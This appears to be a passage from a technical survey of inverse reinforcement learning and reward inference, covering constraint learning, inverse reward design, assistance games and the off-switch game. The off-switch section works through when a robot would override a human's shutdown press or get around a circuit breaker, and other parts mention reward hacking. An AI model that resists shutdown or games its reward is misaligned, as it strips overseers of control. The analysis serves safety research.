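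None of the three models guarantees the right optimal policies when the learner has the wrong discount factor or dynamics, except in trivial cases. Suppose a driver with a discount factor of 0.9 passes up a gap worth 1 now for one worth 1.2 a second later. A learner that assumes 0.5 will infer that the later gap is worth at least 2. If an engineer then plans with the correct factor of 0.9, the car will wait six seconds for that gap, when the driver would have waited only one. The mistake may stay hidden as long as the planner also uses 0.5. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

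Their theorem requires the optimal policies to match exactly, but they expect a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace the exact-match requirement with a measure of distance between rewards. They conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that mistakes about which options the person had can be catastrophic.

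Hong and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite result under different assumptions. Their bound applies to people whose choices respond smoothly to a reward that can be identified from the data. Skalse and Abate's results cover what can happen without those restrictions. An engineer with a few well-understood features has more reason to rely on the bound than someone fitting a neural network to every state.

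### What a narrow domain changes

In a limited domain, people can often supply the missing assumptions. Everyone agrees that collisions are bad, which rules out a sign-reversed reward for driving. Researchers can give drivers tasks with known goals, study their errors and check what they could see. Skalse and Abate allow that an error-free behavioural model might be possible in a narrow domain, though not for human behaviour in general. They also note that some of their negative results no longer hold when the possible rewards are restricted enough. For example, if only one transition can carry a reward, a wrong discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal.

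Mistakes that most demonstrators share are harder to deal with. Suppose nearly all drivers on a motorway leave short gaps. They may care more about time than about the risk, or they may underestimate how far a car travels before it stops. A self-driving car can imitate them on the same road without knowing which explanation is right, but it needs to know in order to drive as they would want, because the first explanation supports short gaps and the second supports longer ones. Researchers could show the drivers their true stopping distances and record whether they leave longer gaps. If the gaps grow, the drivers had probably misjudged the distance. If not, they may accept the risk, or they may just leave short gaps out of habit.

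## Learning what a system should avoid

Careful people avoid what is prohibited, so their demonstrations contain little evidence about the prohibition. For example, nobody reverses up a slip road in ordinary motorway recordings. That may be because reversing is forbidden, because it is slow and pointless, or because no recorded driver had taken the wrong exit. People also tend to leave prohibitions out of their instructions. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking a friend to make toast in your kitchen. You would be surprised if they broke your plates, but you wouldn't think to tell them not to.

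What a person avoids is informative only when avoiding it means giving something up. A driver who sits in a queue beside an empty hard shoulder is losing time, which suggests that something rules the shoulder out. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) relies on such cases. The learner starts with a known goal, such as a short journey, works out how best to achieve it, and infers that the demonstrator rules out some of the better options they passed up. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) think this suits many tasks, because people can often write down what to do but struggle to list everything to avoid.

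### Prohibitions and large costs

A large enough benefit outweighs a cost, but no benefit outweighs a prohibition. Researchers usually express this with a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function c and a budget ε to the ordinary one:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε

If costs are never negative and the budget is zero, the policy may never do anything that has a cost. This is a hard constraint, or prohibition. A larger budget makes the constraint soft. The policy may then do something with a very high cost, provided it does so rarely enough, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward has a different effect, because the system can incur the penalty as often as the reward for doing so outweighs it.

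A penalty and a ban can fit the same data. Suppose nobody used the hard shoulder in any recorded queue, where it would have saved at most five minutes, and each minute is worth 1 point. With a penalty of 20 points for using the shoulder, a Boltzmann-rational driver with β = 1 would use it about once in three million such queues, so we can't tell the penalty from a ban using the recordings. In an hour-long queue, a car that learned the penalty would take the shoulder, while one that learned the ban would wait. Learning the ban can be worse in other cases, since many people would use the shoulder to get an injured passenger to hospital.

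For a single task, a penalty of the right size usually reproduces the constrained behaviour, but another task may need a different size. Kim and colleagues therefore keep the constraint the same across tasks and let its weight vary. They say this is why ordinary IRL on pooled demonstrations from several tasks isn't enough.

Different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour. According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), inverse constrained reinforcement learning methods generally assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations. A wrong assumption about the reward can lead the learner to infer false constraints. For example, if it assumes that drivers want to save time, and one of them takes scenic roads because she prefers them, it may conclude that motorways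 are forbidden.

### Finding the smallest set of constraints

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the maximum-entropy model of paths. The reward R is known, and the unknown is a set C of forbidden states, actions or features. For N demonstrated paths x,

P(demonstrations | C) = Π exp(R(x)) / Z(C)ᴺ

if every demonstration obeys C, and zero otherwise. Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over the paths that C allows. Forbidding more paths makes Z(C) smaller and so makes the remaining paths more probable. The best single constraint is the one that rules out the most probable paths without ruling out any demonstration.

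In an example from Anwar and colleagues, an agent crosses a river. The lower bridge is the quickest way, but the expert takes the upper bridge because the lower one has a lion on it, which the simulator leaves out. Suppose the model, which doesn't include the lion, gives the lower bridge a probability of 70%, the upper bridge 28% and swimming 2%, and that ten demonstrations all use the upper bridge.

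1. Forbidding the lower bridge raises the probability of the upper one from 28% to 93%. The ten demonstrations together become about 170,000 times as probable.
2. Forbidding swimming as well raises it to 100%, which makes the demonstrations only twice as probable again.

The likelihood still improves at the second step, and it would keep improving until the learner had forbidden everything the expert didn't do. Scobee and Sastry prevent this by adding one constraint at a time and stopping when the next one hardly brings the model's predictions closer to the demonstrations, as measured by the KL divergence. The divergence falls by 1.20 at the first step and 0.07 at the second, so with their threshold of 0.1, the learner would forbid the lower bridge but not swimming. They also prove that the first two constraints chosen this way rule out paths with at least 75% of the total probability that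 the best possible pair would rule out. This guarantee falls towards 63% as the number of constraints grows.

If the river has crocodiles in it, the learner has missed a real prohibition. This makes little difference while both bridges are standing, but it matters if someone uses the same constraints after a flood has washed the bridges away. Something similar happened in Scobee and Sastry's test on a grid of 81 cells. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left. The goal was to the right, so the model gave that move a low probability even without the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the fit looked excellent, but many of the inferred constraints were false.

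They also divided a floor into one-foot squares and recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on it. They first used walks without the obstacle to learn a reward for distance, then looked for forbidden squares. The algorithm marked enough of the squares the obstacle covered to make visits to the rest unlikely, but it also marked three squares that were free. Scobee and Sastry didn't compare their algorithm with another method in either test.

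The method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration obeys it. In real traffic recordings, one car broken down on the hard shoulder would rule out avoiding the shoulder as a candidate constraint. The formula also mishandles random outcomes, the problem that led Ziebart and colleagues to causal entropy.

### Constraints as neural networks

Testing every state and action in turn isn't feasible for a robot with continuous movements. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network ζ(s, a), which is near 1 for what it allows and near 0 for what it forbids. Training alternates between two steps:

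1. Train a policy to earn as much of the known reward as it can within what ζ allows.
2. Raise ζ for the demonstrator's behaviour and lower it for the policy's.

An extra term pushes ζ towards 1 everywhere, so the network forbids as little as possible. Because ζ never quite reaches 1, a budget of zero would rule out every policy. The researchers therefore use a very small budget, which makes their hard constraint slightly soft in practice.

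The researchers compared ICRL with a plain classifier, trained to distinguish the expert's paths from those of a policy that ignores the constraints, and with a version of GAIL that also received the known reward. In the first test, an agent was supposed to drive round a track collecting 3 points from each golden tile, but could earn more by stepping back and forth on one tile. In the other two tests, a simulated cheetah and a four-legged ant earned points for distance, and the researchers forbade a region behind them because moving backwards was easier. ICRL and the GAIL version both matched the expert, while the classifier did much worse.

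The difference between ICRL and GAIL appeared when the researchers transferred the ant's constraints to a simple point robot with a different goal and to an ant with two disabled legs. All three methods avoided every violation, so counting violations would not have distinguished them. But only the agents using ICRL's constraints matched the expert. Both baselines earned less than an agent that ignored the constraints, even though breaking one ended the run, because they had forbidden so much that the new robots couldn't do their tasks. For the point robot, the researchers had also restricted the network's inputs to position, which gave the learner a strong hint about what kind of constraint to find.

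The policy in step 1 learns about a prohibition partly by breaking it, which is harmless in a simulator but dangerous on a road. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) tries to avoid this by using the mathematical conditions that an optimal demonstration must satisfy. A constraint on single states also can't express a rule about order, such as stopping before entering a junction, so *ILCL* (2025) learns rules in temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences.

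### Using several tasks to avoid forbidding too much

Kim and colleagues explain why learned constraints are often too cautious. Maximum-entropy policies give every reachable state some probability, so the learner visits states the expert didn't. The constraint that best separates the learner's behaviour from the expert's forbids all of those states. For example, a learner that has only watched drivers stay on the motorway might forbid every exit.

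Kim and colleagues propose learning one constraint from several tasks. For example, some drivers take an exit, so exits must be allowed. None of them uses the hard shoulder, although it would save time on many trips, so it is probably forbidden. For each task, the learner trains a policy that maximizes reward under the current constraint. It then picks the constraint that best separates all these policies from all the experts, and repeats. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) had already described a method for learning shared constraints. The method samples paths that would have been better than the demonstrated ones and looks for an unsafe region that explains why nobody took them. Kim and colleagues object that such sampling is difficult in high-dimensional problems.

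In simulated control tasks, Kim and colleagues recovered the true constraint in some cases when they restricted the set of candidates. With neural networks, they achieved the weaker result of matching the experts' safety and performance. They also give a condition under which the demonstrations determine the constraint exactly. It requires as many different expert policies as there are state–action pairs, each from a task in which the constraint stops the expert from doing better. On Scobee and Sastry's grid, with 81 cells and eight moves, that would be 648 policies. Kim and colleagues call the condition strong, and in practice they rely on a sensible set of candidates instead.

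Extra tasks help only if they include reasons to do what the system should avoid, such as reversing on a motorway. What the system should avoid can also depend on context. Liu and colleagues point out that the safe distance during a merge is shorter in slow, congested traffic and longer in bad weather, so a single fixed distance would be too strict for some merges and too lax for others.

Other methods accept some risk to perform better. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, combine expected reward and an estimate of safety in one action value. Their learner may take a step that could be unsafe if the rest of the path looks promising enough. This reduces over-caution by again treating the prohibition as a penalty that enough reward can outweigh, which is reasonable for a rule against late deliveries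 but not for one against hitting pedestrians.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers who write a reward by hand leave out prohibitions too. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) gives the example of an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt paths, so she never considers lava, and a robot that optimizes her reward as written may drive straight through it.

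Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the environments she had in mind. It assumes that she was likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces there is good by her true standards. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote, w the true ones, and μ(w̃) the average feature totals that the robot collects in the training environment when it follows w̃. The likelihood is

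P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·μ(w̃)) / Σ_v exp(β w·μ(v))

The sum runs over every set of weights v she could have written, and β measures how good she is at writing rewards. Multiplying the likelihood by a prior over w gives the posterior.

Suppose her training map has two routes to the target, one crossing ten cells of dirt and the other crossing four cells of dirt and two of grass. Dirt is worth −1 per cell, and the true weight on grass is either −5 or −1. She writes a reward that sends the robot around the grass. With β = 1 and both weights equally likely beforehand, the same calculation as for the walker and the lawn gives a 98% probability that grass is worth −5.

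The map contains no lava, so the lava total is zero whatever she writes. The weight on lava therefore drops out of the likelihood, and its posterior equals its prior. Suppose −5, 0 and 5 are equally likely under the prior. On a new map, the robot can either cross three cells of dirt and three of lava or go around on ten cells of dirt.

| True weight on lava | Crossing | Going round |
|---|---|---|
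| −5 | −18 | −10 |
| 0 | −3 | −10 |
| 5 | 12 | −10 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally gives lava a weight of zero and crosses it. A robot that plans with the posterior mean also crosses, because the mean weight is zero. A cautious robot that chooses the route with the best worst case goes around, because the worst case is −10 for going around and −18 for crossing.

This result depends on what the planner scores as zero. If it measures each route relative to crossing, then crossing always scores 0 and going round scores −22 in the worst case, so the planner drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results with the average feature totals from training, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. They also found it safer to take the worst case separately at each step than once for the whole route.

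The inverse reward design experiments used training maps that were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps that were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for lava. In another, two sensors agreed during training, but on the test maps lava produced readings like the target's on one sensor and like grass on the other. In both versions, a robot using inverse reward design with worst-case planning entered lava in fewer runs than a robot that followed the written reward literally.

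The method also helped when the robot had no lava feature and received 50 raw measurements per cell. The task was much harder for every method when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The researchers generated the written rewards themselves, so the results don't show how well the likelihood describes real designers, whose mistakes may be more systematic.

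The worst-case planner avoids anything new, good or bad. If the new terrain were worth 5 per cell, going round it would lose 22 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold, and they expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) offers another remedy, in which the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments and the learner combines them as evidence. A reward written for one environment with lava would show the learner how to treat lava, but someone would still have to think of including it.

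To compute the likelihood, the learner also needs the set of rewards the designer could have written. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists this set and the robot's planning method as known inputs. If the designer had only three rewards to choose from, her choice is much weaker evidence of what she wants than if she could have written any reward.

### Inferring preferences from the state of a room

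*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* needs neither demonstrations nor a carefully written reward. If a robot enters a room where a vase is standing in the middle of the floor, unbroken, the people who live there have probably been walking round it. The researchers' method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), looks for the reward weights θ that make the room's present state s₀ most probable:

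P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(path | θ), over all paths of T steps that end in s₀

The learner uses the maximum-causal-entropy model of behaviour to consider what the person could have done over the past T steps, and weights each possible past by how well it explains the state of the room.

Suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase would knock it over on half of their trips across the room, and someone who cares never would. If both kinds of person were equally likely beforehand, an intact vase after one trip raises the probability that the person cares to 67%. If it is still intact after five trips, the probability is 97%. If nobody walks past the vase, it would be intact either way, so its condition is not evidence of whether the person cares.

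The researchers tested RLSP against three baselines in small gridworlds where the robot's instructions left something out. The first baseline followed the instructions literally, the second penalised any change to the room's features, and the third, relative reachability, penalised actions that put states out of reach.

| Task | Literal | No changes | Reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
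| Avoid a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Collect apples without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Use batteries to keep the train running, as instructed | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| The same, without instructions about the train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase far from the person's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

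The baseline that penalised changes immediately broke the toy train, because a broken train stays in the same place. RLSP inferred that the train's position didn't matter. RLSP failed in the last task because the person's route never went near the vase. When the researchers withheld the person's starting position, RLSP considered more possible routes, including some that passed the vase, and then avoided the vase.

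RLSP therefore depends on a model of what people did before the robot arrived. If it assumes too short a past, it learns little, because a step or two could serve many goals. If it assumes too long a past, it still learns to avoid the vase but underestimates how much people want apples, because picking only two in 100 steps would suggest little interest in them. It also needs a model of how the room changes by itself to separate those changes from the ones people caused. In these tests, the researchers gave it the dynamics and hand-coded the features. For every method, they also tuned the balance between the instructions and the added preferences or penalties.

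RLSP can miss preferences for things that people did nothing to bring about. The researchers give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which RLSP would not infer that people want. RLSP can also infer preferences that people don't have. When one of two batteries was gone and the train was running, it inferred that the person wanted the train to run but also that they disliked batteries. A robot that infers tasks from the state of a room may also start picking apples when someone has asked it to do something else. The researchers suggest separating what the person was trying to do from what they were careful not to disturb, or having the robot point out the conflict and ask.

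## Learning from comparisons, corrections and cooperation

People show a robot what they want in many ways besides demonstrating a task. They say which of two attempts was better, push its arm away from a laptop, or switch it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each of these acts as a choice from a set of options, even if the person never listed the options. The Boltzmann-rational model then covers all of them:

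P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))), summed over every option c′ in C

C is the set of options, r is the reward, and ψ(c) is the robot path that option c stands for. If an option could stand for several paths, the formula uses their average reward.

| Act | Options | Path each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two paths shown | That path |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | That path |
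| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Off switch | Press it or leave it alone | Stopping on the spot, or continuing as planned |
| Instruction | Every instruction that makes sense for the task | Any path consistent with it |
| Praise or punishment | Either one | The robot's path for praise, the path the person expected for punishment |

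The written reward in inverse reward design fits too, as a choice among the rewards the designer could have written.

Suppose a delivery robot has to get past a lawn. If its owner prefers a 10-minute path to a 6-minute route across the grass, the calculation is the same as for the walker, and the probability that crossing carries a 4-point penalty rises from 50% to 88%. A demonstration of the 10-minute path gives the learner more information, because the owner also passed up every other route, including those that end somewhere else. If the owner nudges the robot off the grass at one point, the learner infers that the bent route is better than the planned one. But every bent route ends at the same place, so the nudge doesn't tell the learner anything about the destination.

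Now suppose the robot is about to step onto the grass. Delivering the parcel is worth 3 points and the remaining four minutes subtract 2, so continuing is worth 1 if the owner doesn't mind the grass and −3 if they do. Stopping is worth 0. With β = 1, an owner who minds presses the switch 95% of the time, and one who doesn't presses it 27% of the time. A press therefore raises the probability that the owner minds from 50% to 78%. Leaving the switch alone lowers it to 6%, so here not pressing is stronger evidence than pressing.

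The learner combines several acts by multiplying their probabilities, which assumes the acts are independent given the reward. After both the comparison and the press, the probability is 96%. The learner can also work out which kind of feedback to request next. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

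The kind of feedback a person chooses to give is also informative. If an owner switches the robot off when a nudge would have corrected its position, they probably object to something else as well.

### When the learner assumes the wrong options

The learner usually has to guess which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger pack will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The same mistake can happen with the off switch. If the delivery robot's owner was indoors and couldn't see the robot, the fact that they left the switch alone is no evidence of what they want, but a robot that assumes they were watching becomes 94%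 sure that they don't mind the grass.

If the person chooses something the robot thought impossible, the error is obvious, and the robot can fall back on safe behaviour. Freedman and colleagues therefore studied errors where the person's choice is one the robot thought possible. They simulated demonstrators on four grids containing lava and a goal, and compared the robot's behaviour when it assumed the wrong options with its behaviour when it assumed the right ones. The table gives the average value lost under the true reward, with 24 cases in each row.

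| Is the best option open to the person? | Options the learner assumes | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Too many | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 |

The first two averages cancel exactly because, when the best option is in both sets, the person picks it whichever set is theirs. Swapping the person's set with the learner's therefore leaves the choice unchanged and reverses the sign of the loss. The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors didn't change what the robot did.

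The last row is much worse because the person's choice can be the worst option on the learner's list. In one example, the demonstrator could take only two long routes through lava and chose the one with slightly less lava. The learner's list contained that route and several shorter ones with less lava, so the learner inferred that the person wanted a long walk through lava when the person wanted the opposite.

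Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since this makes the last case less likely. This advice can still lead to errors, as in the peanuts example, where the mistake was to assume an option that the shopper never noticed. On the grids, that kind of error caused about a ninth as much loss as the worst kind. These averages come from randomly chosen sets of options, though, and real people overlook options for systematic reasons. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although the best route avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. The robot lost 0.67, almost three times the average for assuming too many options when the best one isn't open to the person.

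### Using rankings to do better than the demonstrator

A learner can outperform its demonstrator if people also say which demonstrations are better. It can then infer what makes some demonstrations better than others and improve on the best one in the same way.

Suppose someone ranks three recorded drives whose totals for speed and short gaps are (4, 4) for the worst, (5, 3) for the middle one and (6, 2) for the best. A reward of speed minus short gaps scores them 0, 2 and 4. The policy with totals (8, 3) from the earlier worked example scores 5, so a planner using this reward would outscore every recorded drive. However, a reward that only penalizes short gaps fits the ranking equally well and scores the same policy below the best drive. To distinguish between the two rewards, the learner needs a ranked pair in which one drive is faster and the other has fewer short gaps.

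Poor demonstrations can also provide information about the reward that good ones don't. Castro, Li and Zhang (2019) prove this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* with an example in which the expert always takes the best of three actions. The second action is slightly worse and the third is terrible, but a reward that treats both as equally bad explains the expert's behavior perfectly. Their method searches for feature weights that separate the ranks by the widest margins. On a 16-by-16 grid, it did at least 20% better than Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. They also applied it to GPS data from taxis in Hangzhou, ranking drivers by how little of the day they spent without a passenger. These experiments are limited, but the proof doesn't depend on them. Castro explains in a preamble that a conference rejected the paper in 2011, that he posted it almost unchanged, and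 that he wouldn't submit it for review in that form.

T-REX, which Daniel Brown, Scott Niekum and others published in 2019, applies the idea to neural networks. It cuts ranked demonstrations into pieces and trains a reward network to predict which of two pieces comes from the higher-ranked demonstration. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the learned reward. Bayesian reward extrapolation, described earlier, learns from ranked pairs in the same way but keeps a posterior over reward functions. D-REX, a follow-up to T-REX, needs no human rankings. It copies the demonstrator's policy, adds increasing amounts of noise to the copy, and assumes that noisier behaviour is worse. This assumption is reasonable for a competent demonstrator, but D-REX can't identify mistakes that the demonstrator always makes.

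### Combining preferences with good and bad demonstrations

The usual way to use both demonstrations and preferences is to train a reward on the demonstrations first and then fine-tune it on the preferences. The learner may then forget what only the demonstrations showed. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, propose a method called LEOPARD that trains on everything at once. It converts all the feedback into orderings: good demonstrations rank above the learner's own attempts, which rank above bad demonstrations, and each stated preference ranks one piece of behaviour above another. For every path i in an ordering, the method tries to raise

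exp(β R(i)) / [exp(β R(i)) + Σ exp(β R(k))], summed over the paths k ranked below i

This avoids Jeon and colleagues' sum over every possible demonstration, because the formula includes only paths that the learner has recorded. The training loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these fractions. Any pair that the reward puts in the wrong order contributes at least log 2, so a total loss below log 2 means that the reward agrees with every ordering.

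The method repeatedly collects new preferences, refits the reward and trains the policy. The table gives average scores under the true reward when half of the feedback was preferences and half was good demonstrations. For each of the two rival methods, it gives the score from its best setting on each task.

| Method | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
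| Deep maximum entropy, then preferences | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |
| Adversarial imitation with preferences | 25 | −172 | −684 | 150 |

The Cliff Walking averages exclude runs in which the agent kept falling off the cliff (2 of 16 for LEOPARD and 7 of 16 for the second method). With good demonstrations alone, deep maximum entropy scored higher than LEOPARD on that task (849 to 580), even though the researchers excluded three LEOPARD runs and no deep maximum entropy runs.

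More kinds of feedback didn't always help. With the total amount of feedback held roughly constant, replacing half of the good demonstrations with bad ones raised the Cliff Walking score from 580 to 883 but lowered the Ant score from 3,000 to 754. All the feedback was artificial, with preferences generated by the Boltzmann formula that LEOPARD assumes and demonstrations by agents trained on the true reward or its negative.

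LEOPARD also assumes that the good demonstrations are better than anything the learner will do. If the learner surpassed its demonstrators, training would lower the reward for the learner's better behaviour. The method therefore suits skilled demonstrators better than the mediocre ones T-REX was designed for.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In all of these methods, the person provides evidence and the machine interprets it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a game in which both act. The human and the robot receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both their actions, and θ, a parameter that encodes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it by watching the human. It always aims to maximise the human's reward, so a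 robot that sees someone wanting coffee learns to fetch coffee for them rather than to want coffee itself.

Efficient behaviour is often a poor way to teach in this game. In an example from the paper, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

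Let θ be 0.49, and let the robot initially consider every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The calculation is short:

1. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. The total is 46.92.
2. A human who is teaching makes one of each, worth 1. The robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total is 51.

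The human gives up 0.02 in reward and gains 4.1 from the robot's better choice. Choosing one of each is best whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. This choice works even if the robot runs ordinary IRL and infers from the mixture that θ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect people to depart from expert behaviour in order to communicate, as Ho and colleagues' participants did when demonstrating a task.

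In the same example, the robot may ask a question or wait because learning about θ first raises the expected value of its choice. If it had to act before learning anything, its best choice would be 50 of each, with an expected value of 50. If it knew θ first, the expected value would be 67.8. A question that reveals θ is therefore worth asking if asking reduces the reward by less than 17.8. Waiting to see what a teaching human makes is worth almost as much, because the human's two items reveal nearly everything the robot needs for its choice. Asking and waiting both follow from maximising a reward the robot doesn't know, so no one has to program them separately.

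Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the best pair of strategies by reducing the game to a decision problem for a single agent that can't observe θ. They prove that the robot needs to remember only its current beliefs about θ, not the whole history. The reduced problem is still hard to solve. The solution also assumes that the two players agreed on their strategies beforehand, which real people and robots haven't done. If a person acts out of habit, they could mislead a robot that expects their actions to be chosen to teach it about θ.

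### The off-switch argument

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that uncertainty about the goal can remove this reason. In the game, the robot considers an action whose value to the human is U. It can act at once, bypassing the switch; switch itself off, for a value of 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

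If the robot thinks there is an 80% chance the action is worth 4 and a 20% chance it is worth −10, acting at once has an expected value of 3.2 − 2 = 1.2. If it waits, a human who always judges correctly allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 3.2. The robot gains 2 by leaving the switch alone. With such a human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

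This depends on the human's decision carrying information. If the robot thought the switch worked at random, like a power cut, waiting would give it only part of the value of acting, and it would never strictly prefer to wait.

One objection is that the reason to wait disappears as the robot becomes more certain:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who is wrong 10% of the time |
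|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.20 | 3.20 | 2.68 |
| 99% | 3.86 | 3.96 | 3.55 |
| 100% | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.60 |

At 99% confidence, the robot waits only if the human is wrong less than about 2.5% of the time, and people are rarely that reliable. Learning people's preferences reduces a system's uncertainty, so its deference may fade with use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and proves that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

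Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot should sometimes defer less to people. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows better than the toddler what to do. They also point out that even when a robot knows exactly what a human values, the human may know facts that the robot lacks, so a robot that allows for this still has a reason to wait for the human's decision.

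Both replies assume that the robot's confidence is justified, which it may not be if the prior is wrong. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the action is good when it is really worth −10, and knows that the human is wrong 10% of the time. If the human presses the switch, the robot's confidence falls only to 92%. Continuing still has an expected value of 2.8, so the robot would override the press if it could. A second press, if the robot treated it as independent evidence, would lower its confidence to 55% and make stopping the better choice. But if the prior had given the truth zero probability, no number of presses would correct the robot's belief. Bayesian IRL can produce this kind of misplaced confidence, as it did in the lawn example when the true penalty was not among the candidates.

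A broader prior helps only if it includes the truth. In a limited domain, it is safer to use a shutdown mechanism that doesn't depend on the robot's beliefs. If a warehouse robot can't reach its own circuit breaker, cutting the power will stop it regardless of what it has inferred. The off-switch argument still gives a reason to expect the robot to cooperate, but it is no longer the only safeguard. The breaker is a less reliable safeguard against a system capable enough to get around it.

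### AssistanceZero

Researchers now usually call these games assistance games. Until recently, they had solved only tiny ones, typically with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger one in the video game Minecraft. A person sees the plan of a house and builds it from blocks, while an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. The building area measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks and allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players gain 1 point for each correct block placed or removed and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

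PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks and adding a training signal for correct placement helped slightly. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks could be dangerous, because it might then gain by stopping the human from building.

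Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from acting on it. A neural network watches the game and predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate possible moves and picks a promising one, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess. With a simulated human building houses that were not in the training data, the results were:

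| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The algorithm also needs a model of the human to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models with recordings of five people. The two that assumed people maximise reward, one of them approximately Boltzmann-rational, predicted actions badly, built much too fast and produced the worst assistants. Models that copied the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly, probably because their errors compounded. The researchers chose a model that plans ahead while staying close to the copied behaviour. After ten minutes of building alone, it had finished 75% of the house, compared with 80% for people, 41% for the corresponding copying model and at least 99% for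 both reward maximisers.

They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's language models. One learned to predict a builder's next action without seeing the plan. The other was the same model after supervised fine-tuning to imitate an expert human assistant. These two built 2.3% and 2.9% of the house for the simulated human, while AssistanceZero built 26%. The fine-tuned assistant had only about nine recorded games to imitate, so this is weak evidence against imitation in general. They did not test training on people's preferences, which language model developers also use. They explain that this would require people to judge single moves, and it is hard to say whether a step left is more helpful than a step up.

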